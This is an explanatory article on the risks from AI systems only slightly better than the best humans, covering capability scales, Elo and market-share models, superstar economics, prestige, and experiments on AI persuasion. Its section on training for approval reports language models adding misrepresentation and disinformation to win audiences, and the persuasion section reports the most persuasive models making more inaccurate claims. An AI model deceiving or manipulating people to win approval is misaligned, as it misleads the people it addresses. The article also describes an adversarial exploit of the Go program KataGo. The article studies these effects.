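# Risks from AI Systems Slightly Better Than the Best Humans

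## What counts as slightly better than the best humans?

AI systems have beaten the best people at some tasks for decades. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and programs later beat the best players of Go and other games. Most writing on the dangers of AI that exceeds human ability is about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than everyone at nearly everything. By contrast, a system only slightly better than the best people still loses to them sometimes, and experts may be able to follow much of its work. It can also be better than them at one task and worse at another that looks very similar.

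The risks people raise about such systems include shifts in money and esteem, influence over people's opinions and values, changes in what researchers work on and, at the extreme, catastrophe. How seriously to take each risk depends on how far the systems surpass the best humans, and at which tasks. Few authors discuss this range of ability explicitly, so much of the argument about it draws on weaker systems, theory and other fields.

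### Weakly and strongly superhuman

The most usable definition comes from Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Within one domain, a machine's performance can be:

- *optimal*: no better performance is possible;
- *strongly superhuman*: ahead of every human by a wide margin;
- *weakly superhuman*: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans every time;
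- *par-human*: roughly level with most people, stronger at some points and weaker at others;
- *subhuman*: worse than most humans.

A system slightly better than the best humans is weakly superhuman, meaning that it beats the champion more often than it loses and beats nearly everyone else every time. One victory does not meet that standard. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese startup Sakana AI finished ahead of all 804 human entrants in a four-hour contest on the programming site AtCoder. But its overall rating was equivalent to about 66th place among the site's active users, as CNews reported in *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), and it had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

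On some tasks, no AI system can outperform the best humans. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program that plays perfectly is optimal but not superhuman.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a separate notion. It calls an agent "efficient" relative to you if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict in advance. For estimates, this means you cannot tell which way the agent will be wrong. For actions, it means you cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. Stock prices are a familiar comparison, since they are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* uses the example of a strong chess engine. When the engine makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that they have missed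 something. But when Arbital's contributors were writing, they held that engines far stronger than any human still made some moves that a grandmaster with hours to think could correctly identify as mistakes.

A system can be stronger than the best people, meaning it gets better results on average, without being efficient relative to them, meaning it makes no mistakes they can see. A weakly superhuman system will usually fall short of efficiency, because when a champion beats it, the champion has normally seen something it missed. A commenter under the Arbital entry doubted that efficiency matters much as a threshold, arguing that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. Arbital's entry on superintelligence similarly suggests that many or most alignment problems ought to appear before a system gets that far.

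### Other scales, and where a small lead falls on them

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had earlier used "weak" and "strong" quite differently. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs faster. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes on the captors' clock, so weak superhumanity in Vinge's sense is an enormous advantage. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. Vinge illustrated this with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might never reach a human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

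Arbital distinguishes AI systems by the size of their lead over humans, and Vinge by the source of that lead. The two distinctions are easy to confuse in practice, because a system whose work is only as good as an expert's may still finish it much faster than any expert could. From here on, "weakly superhuman" has Arbital's meaning.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), rates AI systems on performance and generality. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill. Level 4, "Exceptional", begins at the 99th percentile of those adults, and Level 5, "Superhuman", requires outperforming 100% of humans. Its examples of narrow systems at Level 4 are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its narrow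 examples at Level 5 are AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

A system slightly better than the best people falls near the boundary between DeepMind's Levels 4 and 5. A system can reach the 99th percentile, the threshold for Level 4, while a thousand out of 100,000 skilled players are still better than it. Level 5 covers both a program that narrowly beats the champion and one that no human will ever beat again. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee and lost one, which fits "better than all humans most of the time" but doesn't quite fit either level.

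In *From AGI to ASI*, a later DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the bar for superintelligence much higher. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would perhaps be ten times faster. A system could therefore beat every individual alive at many tasks and remain well short of ASI. Such a system would fall between the two terms, as would one at expert level across a broad set of tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues say they draw no finer distinctions because their purpose does not need them.

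### Measuring a lead

The difference in ability between an AI system and the best people is a capability gap. (The same term covers the gap between a system and whoever checks its work.) Where two sides compete directly, the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the higher-rated player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half:

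$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

For a gap of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%. For 200 points, it is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, which gives 76%. For 400 points, it is exactly 0.1, which gives 91%.

A system rated 100 points above the world champion is clearly better but still concedes more than a third of the game points. Arbital gives no number at which a weak lead becomes a strong one. With a 400-point lead, the system concedes about one game point in eleven, and somewhere around there "most of the time" begins to understate its advantage. Chess engines passed that level long ago. The best are rated near 3700, while the top-rated human stood at about 2840 in 2025. That gap implies an expected score above 99% for the engine, though engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable because they come from separate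 pools of games. Deep Blue, with an estimated rating of 2850, would score barely above even against that human.

Small leads are also hard to confirm. If no games are drawn, a player who is truly 100 Elo points stronger needs about fifty games before a typical score is two standard errors above even, but most famous contests between people and machines were single events.

Many tasks have no opponent, so the system and humans have to be compared by their scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes taking the average difference in quality between the system and a group of experts over a family of tasks, dividing it by its standard error, and counting the system as ahead when the result passes a threshold such as 2. This establishes that a lead is real but is a poor guide to its size, because the standard error shrinks as tasks accumulate. With 400 tasks,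 a lead of only one tenth of a standard deviation passes the threshold. For work such as persuasion, researchers first have to choose what to score.

### Which humans, with what tools, in how much time

"The best human" can mean several things, and a system may be ahead on one reading and behind on another.

Whether a system is better than the best humans depends on which people it is compared with, and whether they work alone or together. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, are competitions for school students, so the top human score there belongs to an extremely gifted teenager and is a poor measure of what the best working mathematician or engineer can do. A system that outperforms any single biologist may still do worse than a laboratory, let alone a whole research field, which is the standard Genewein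 and colleagues use.

How well the best humans perform depends on the tools they have. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology improves. Taken to an absurd extreme, this means that people with enough time could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the human baseline at 2010 technology. For years, a person working with a chess engine could beat an engine playing alone, and that advantage began to disappear only around 2016.

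How long people have to work matters as much. After an OpenAI system won an open-ended optimisation contest in July 2026, the previous year's human winner, Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho), guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that the number was hard to predict (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). If he is right, the system was far ahead over the two days of the contest but might have had no lead over a week or two.

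A claim that a system is "better than the best humans" needs to include the conditions of the comparison. For example, a judge can check whether a system is "better than any one person without AI tools, within ten hours."

### Uneven ability

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale. If a system is rated 100 points above the champion, and the champion 300 above a strong amateur, then the system is 400 above the amateur and should win almost every time. Real ability doesn't fit a single scale as neatly, because a system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar. This is called "uneven ability", and the best-documented case occurs within a single game.

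KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. At a setting where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo considered ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent the resulting cycle, in which the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the opponent.

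People could use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues report that he even beat a highly ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional win virtually every game against any opponent. Through most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive loss.

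KataGo's developers then trained the program on the kind of positions that had given it trouble. The original opponent won none of 50 games against one updated version. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against a version from the same line. They also found that each win now took more computing power, so with much more training of KataGo, the weakness might take too much computing power to find. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually fragile.

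KataGo is strongly superhuman on average, so this experiment does not show how a weakly superhuman system would behave. But since a system that far ahead of humans can still have such a weakness, it is reasonable to infer that a weakly superhuman system could have one too.

General-purpose systems are uneven across tasks as well as within them. Morris and colleagues expect a single system to sit at several of their levels at once, and they worry that abilities could arrive in a dangerous order, such as strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach the median human level overall will already be superhuman at many tasks.

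### Where systems stood in late 2026

Contest programming offers the clearest cases of AI systems outperforming the best people. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against twelve human finalists, all among the strongest in the world. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. There were two problems that no finalist solved. The system also won the open-ended heuristic division, on a problem the organisers had chosen to favour people. OpenAI sponsored the event, and the information about the system's makeup and lack of internet access comes from its staff, but the match was public and the organisers gave out the awards.

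That margin is not small, and it grew quickly. In 2025 OpenAI's entry came second in the heuristic division, and according to Understanding AI the company's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division. OpenAI's systems were therefore only slightly ahead of the best contest programmers for at most a year.

The lead was narrower at the IOI of August 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top human scored 498.27, about 7% less. The system's developers reported its score themselves. A press report, 24 Chasa's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (2026), separately gives the same human score.

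In mathematics the contests have run out of room. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, say that their models earned perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, and Xiaohongshu says that the organisers' official process graded the answers. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). A perfect score against a perfect score is a tie, and the test cannot show who would win on harder problems. (A year earlier, AI systems had reached gold-medal level but trailed five perfect human contestants.)

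Research mathematics has no such ceiling, but it also has no objective way to score performance. Genewein and colleagues list a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of manuscripts that an AI system generated in one batch. Many of the manuscripts are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. For both examples, they cite OpenAI, the developer. A proof that passes such a check is correct regardless of who announces it, provided the formal statement matches the problem people care about. Mathematicians still have to judge how difficult and important the result is.

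Evidence from long software tasks provides the least direct comparison between AI systems and the best people. Genewein and colleagues, citing Bun's creator, mention that AI translated Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is very fast, but without a strong human team doing the same job, we can't tell whether the best engineers would have produced better code. Researchers also track such work by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. This measure also has substantial errors.

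## How could a small lead concentrate money, praise and attention?

In some markets, income depends far more on who is best than on how much better they are. A singer slightly better than her nearest rival may earn many times as much. "The Economics of Superstars" (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) gives economists' standard explanation for this. If it also applies to AI, a weakly superhuman system could earn most of the money in its field. Praise and attention work somewhat differently, and most of the research on them concerns people.

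### Rosen's argument

Rosen's argument depends on two conditions. The first is that buyers cannot make up for low quality by buying more. For example, several mediocre operations do not add up to a good one. Rosen suggested that most patients would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than other surgeons.

The second condition is that serving more customers costs little. A singer puts the same effort into a recording whether a thousand people buy it or a million.

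Suppose a singer becomes slightly better than her rivals. She can raise her price a little, or keep it the same and draw away their listeners. Serving extra listeners costs her almost nothing, so she has no reason to turn them away. Her income is her price times her number of listeners, and both can rise with quality, so her income rises faster than her quality does. A slightly better surgeon can also charge more, but can operate on only a limited number of patients.

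Software meets the second condition well. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for, although each answer still uses some electricity and computing time. Whether software meets the first condition depends on the task. A bank looking for security flaws in its code wants the best available search, because a single missed flaw could be very expensive. Someone writing a party invitation will probably accept any software that does the job adequately.

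Economists disagree about how general Rosen's result is. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that a few sellers can take most of the earnings even in markets without Rosen's cost conditions, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings. Rosen's result may also apply less to AI developers than to star singers, who stay rich because nobody else sounds like them. A developer with a slight lead may have several rivals close behind. Competition would then push prices down towards the cost of running the models, and customers would keep most of the benefit.

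### How much of the market would a small lead win?

A simple model makes the argument more concrete. Suppose one AI system competes with 100 equally good humans, and each buyer chooses one of the 101. Economists often assume that a buyer's liking for each option is its quality multiplied by a number *k*, plus a random amount for personal taste. Under the usual assumption about that randomness, the AI's share of the market is:

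$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{kd}}{e^{kd} + 100}$$

Here *d* is the AI's lead in quality and *k* is how sharply buyers respond to quality. Each of the 100 humans adds e^0, or 1, to the bottom of the fraction. With no lead, the AI gets 1/101 of the market, about 1%. It gets half when e^(kd) equals 100, so when *kd* is about 4.6.

If the AI had only one human rival, the 100 would become a 1, and the formula would have the same shape as the Elo formula for expected scores. The two can therefore be put side by side:

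| *kd* | Chance that a buyer prefers the AI to one given human | Equivalent Elo lead | AI's share against 100 humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.58 | 64% | 100 | 1.7% |
| 2.3 | 91% | 400 | 9% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 800 | 50% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 1200 | 91% |

If buyers preferred a system 100 Elo points ahead only as often as it won, it would get less than 2% of the market. It would get half only if 99 in 100 buyers chose it when comparing it with any one human.

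A small lead therefore pays well only if buyers choose much more consistently than the system performs. They can do this when they see average performance. For example, a hospital might be choosing between a radiologist and an AI system that is slightly more accurate. The radiologist may well do better on any single scan, but a hospital with error rates from 10,000 scans can pick the system every time. In the formula, the lead *d* is the same whether the hospital judges by one scan or by 10,000, but *k* is much higher with 10,000. With a lead of 0.1, raising *k* from 5 to 46 increases the AI's market share from 1.6% to 50%.

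The model counts every human rival as a separate option, even those who offer nothing new, so increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 cuts the AI's share at *kd* = 4.6 from 50% to 9%. The model also assumes that each human can serve everyone who wants them. In practice, people have limited time, and the customers they turn away may go to the AI whether or not it is better. A low price can also draw customers to the AI, so a system with a large market share may have no lead in quality.

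### When people follow each other

In Rosen's model, buyers know how good each seller is, but real buyers often go by what other people have chosen. Rosen thought that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their success suggests. Adler (2005) disagrees in *Stardom and Talent*, arguing that equally talented people can end up with very different success. Fans enjoy an artist more when they know the artist's work and can discuss it with others, so an artist who happens to start with slightly more fans can keep attracting new ones and become a star.

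Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website to separate quality from popularity. Its 14,341 visitors, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as the measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly split the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where every song started with zero downloads. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

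They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, visitors who could see the counts got a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose alone. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that Rosen's explanation of inequality is incomplete, because some of the winners' advantage came from people influencing each other.

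The median visitor listened to only one song, so much of the effect may have come from which songs people chose to play. The sorted list also mixes the influence of other people's choices with the influence of position, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top. The share of female participants also differed, from 36% in the first run to 74% in the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and press coverage.

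In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inverted ranking did not become real for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity.

A similar process could start with AI systems even if no one is able to judge them. A narrow win over a champion may work like a high download count if it makes the news, and a public leaderboard resembles the sorted list. If so, a small lead could grow into a large difference in popularity. But luck could also make a system with no lead just as popular, and the experiments suggest that this happens most easily when the options are close in quality.

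### Credit and prestige

Similarly, the sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) how well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Part of his evidence came from interviews with Nobel laureates, who said they had received too much credit.

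Merton's later essay, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), includes a case that comes close to a natural experiment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby wrote two papers, published them back to back, and took turns as first author. Hubby was first author of the methods paper, which received about 310 citations. The results paper received about 525, and its first author was Lewontin, who was better known among the geneticists reading the papers. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, though readers may also have found the results more useful than the method.

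Recognition brings scientists resources, which help them do more work and earn more recognition. Merton called this cumulative advantage. An AI developer could similarly use the income and user data from a small lead to build a better system. Merton also warned against assuming that gaps between scientists grow forever, because other processes eventually dampen them.

Prestige is the deference people freely give to those who excel. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, contrast it with dominance, which rests on force or threats. They argue that people defer in exchange for a chance to learn. For example, people who want to learn from the best hunter flatter him and do him favours so that they can spend time near him. Newcomers who can't judge hunting skill can then see whom everyone else defers to and copy that person.

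The evidence that prestige tracks skill is mixed, according to the review *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019). Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted his aim, his strength with a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters were more respected, but a separate study found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. People in that study were asked to name "important" men, and they mostly named men with official positions.

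It's unclear what this theory implies for AI. People can get a chatbot's help with a subscription and don't need to flatter it, so the original reason for deference is missing. But they could still copy whatever others pay attention to, including a machine. Henrich and Gil-White also predict that prestigious people have influence outside their own field. If the same holds for AI, people could trust a system on tasks it does badly because it is famous for a task it does well.

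### Who gets the reward?

A star singer keeps what her talent earns, but an AI system can't own money, so its earnings go to someone else. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, IBM collected the $700,000 winner's prize. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Google DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charity.

Praise can go to the system itself. After the match with Lee, the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, awarded AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank. But people close to a success often take the credit for it. *Power Corrupts Prestige*, an essay on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the examples of bosses who take credit for their employees' work and funders who do the same for scientific progress. The essay offers no data and is about people, but credit seems especially easy to take from an AI system, since it has no career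 to protect and usually doesn't object.

Users can also benefit, since someone who presents an AI system's work as their own gets the praise for it. If only a few people in a profession have access to the system, they may pull ahead of their colleagues. That advantage mostly disappears once everyone has access, but the developer still collects the fees.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, has separate categories for two of these concerns. One is that money and power will gather around those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the other is that human effort will lose its economic and cultural value. Either could happen without the other. For example, a free program could make a skill worthless without making anyone rich.

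### What happened in chess and Go

Chess machines got the most attention as competitors when they were about level with the best humans or only slightly better. Vladimir Kramnik, then the classical world champion, drew a match against the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one against Deep Junior in 2003. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. These matches attracted sponsors and reporters while the result was in doubt, but they largely stopped once engines were clearly better than any human.

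Human players kept their audience as chess engines overtook them. World championship matches between people still have prize funds of over $1 million, and Magnus Carlsen became world famous when a program on a phone could beat him. Tournaments between engines feature stronger chess but have a much smaller following. Spectators evidently want to watch people compete, so their *k* for move quality in the share formula is low.

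For chess players who want to find the best move, *k* is very high. Professionals prepare with engines, which no human adviser can replace. Rosen's argument correctly predicts who gets the customers, but not who gets the money. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is free, and volunteers do much of the work on it.

Professional Go also continued after 2016, although players now train with AI. But Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Lee still had fans and could still win prizes, but it troubled him that the best human was no longer the best player.

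It is hard to know how much weight to give one player's decision to retire. Lee was past his peak and had been in a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association. He also kept playing for more than three years after his match with AlphaGo, in which he won a game. By the time he retired, Go programs were much further ahead, so his case is better evidence about the effects of a large lead than a small one.

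### Does it matter that a machine made it?

Experiments on art and poetry suggest that many people care who made a work, though perhaps less than they care who is playing in a competition such as chess or Go. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar report six experiments with nearly 3,000 participants. People valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even if they said they couldn't tell it apart from human work.

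Porter and Machery found a similar penalty in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Readers who weren't told who wrote each poem tended to rate AI poems above poems by famous poets on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Readers who believed that a poem was by AI gave it lower ratings. This suggests that labeling a poem as AI-written can cancel a lead that readers would otherwise have perceived. The readers were not experts, so the result does not mean that the AI wrote better poetry than the best poets.

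In the share formula, the label works like a deduction from the lead. If *kd* is 4.6, the AI gets half the market. If the label subtracts 2 from that, the exponent falls to 2.6 and the AI's share to 12%. If the deduction is larger than the lead, the AI does worse than an equally good human would. The same deduction therefore hurts a system with a small lead much more than one with a large lead.

The penalty only applies when people know AI was involved, which gives users a reason to hide their use of it. The penalty may also be weaker for work that people value mainly for its results, such as software or a medical diagnosis.

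### What happens when developers train for approval

If popularity pays so well, companies have a reason to train AI systems on whatever audiences prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how else this training changes a model. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write product sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, and instructed them to stay truthful.

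During training, each model wrote competing versions of a message. The language model GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and chose a favourite. El and Zou trained the models on the versions that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages from before and after training for false claims and other problems, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of its judgements.

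These are the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other rows give the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
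| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In the exception, Llama's posts became more popular while disinformation fell. Misrepresentation rose in Qwen's sales pitches even though they barely became more popular, so greater popularity alone does not explain the increase in deception.

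The headline figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), very close to the simulated result. They did not run the same test for elections or social media.

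The experiment shows a problem with using popularity to measure a lead. After training with text feedback, one model's pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. If customers prefer that pitch, the model looks like a better salesperson, and the seller makes more money. Both models are far weaker than the best human copywriters, so the experiment can't show what a weakly superhuman system would do under the same pressure.

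## How much influence could such systems have over opinions and decisions?

The models in El and Zou's experiment wrote sales pitches and campaign statements but did not compete against professionals. Researchers have since tested stronger models against expert human persuaders, so persuasion is one of the few socially important skills in which AI's lead has been measured directly. AI systems can also affect decisions without trying to persuade anyone, because people ask for their advice and follow it. The evidence on advice comes mainly from forecasting tournaments and from experiments on how people use advice.

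### AI against expert persuaders

The most direct test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They registered their plans before collecting data and ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each person had a text chat with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the median conversation took 14 minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

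The human persuaders included 132 randomly chosen laypeople, 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had competed at world championships. The third experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts had time to research the issues, and the best performers could win £1,000 bonuses. Debaters also had about five practice conversations each, and canvassers earned £140 an hour. The AI systems were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

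In the first two experiments, AI moved people's opinions by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than AI's, and the canvassers' was 5.9 points smaller. The researchers estimated that no individual human was as persuasive as the AI average.

Six points is a wide margin in average performance, since the researchers estimated that persuaders of the same type differed from each other by only about a point. But people's reactions to any single conversation vary a lot. If, for illustration, the change in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points from one conversation to the next, a randomly chosen AI conversation would have a larger effect than a randomly chosen debater's conversation only about 58% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 60 points. A campaign holding thousands of conversations would still choose the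 AI because it cares about the average effect.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, people may be more careful with larger sums than with a £1 bonus they have just received.

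### Where does the lead come from?

In the second experiment, 43 debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The researchers also tested a slowed-down AI that had to match the debaters' typical message length and response time.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
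|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

Coached debaters still did worse than the unrestricted AI but tied with the slowed-down one. This suggests the AI's lead comes mostly from how much it can write in the time available. The AI is more like Vinge's sped-up human-like mind than a mind with better ideas.

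The content of the conversations supports this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People also thought the slowed-down AI had weaker arguments and taught them less, even though it seemed more human to them.

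The experiment can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people, because slowing the AI changed its message length, response time and number of claims together. The instruction to provide information may also work best in long messages, so an AI given instructions suited to short messages might have lost less of its persuasive effect.

The chat software also put the human debaters at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner with prepared answers might do better. The AI's advantage could also shrink in speech. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word message takes about two minutes to say, and many listeners would interrupt before the end. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested only text, so the point about speech is a guess.

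### What makes a model more persuasive?

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), compared 19 AI models with each other. It covered 707 political issues and more than 76,000 UK adults.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of general text, produced the largest gains in persuasiveness, as much as 51%. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Simply instructing models to use facts and evidence raised persuasiveness by 27%, from 8.3 points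 to 10.6.

Model size mattered less. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that they assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points. A developer could therefore gain or lose a small lead in persuasion with an ordinary update, and a group with little money could come close to the leading commercial models.

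Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (published in a journal in 2025), suggests a larger effect. Its 820 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. That would raise a 50% chance to nearly 65%. Without the personal information, the increase was 21.3% and could easily have been due to chance. There were only about 150 debates in each condition, so the larger study is better evidence on personalisation.

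More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims in the *Science* study as accurate. But when researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

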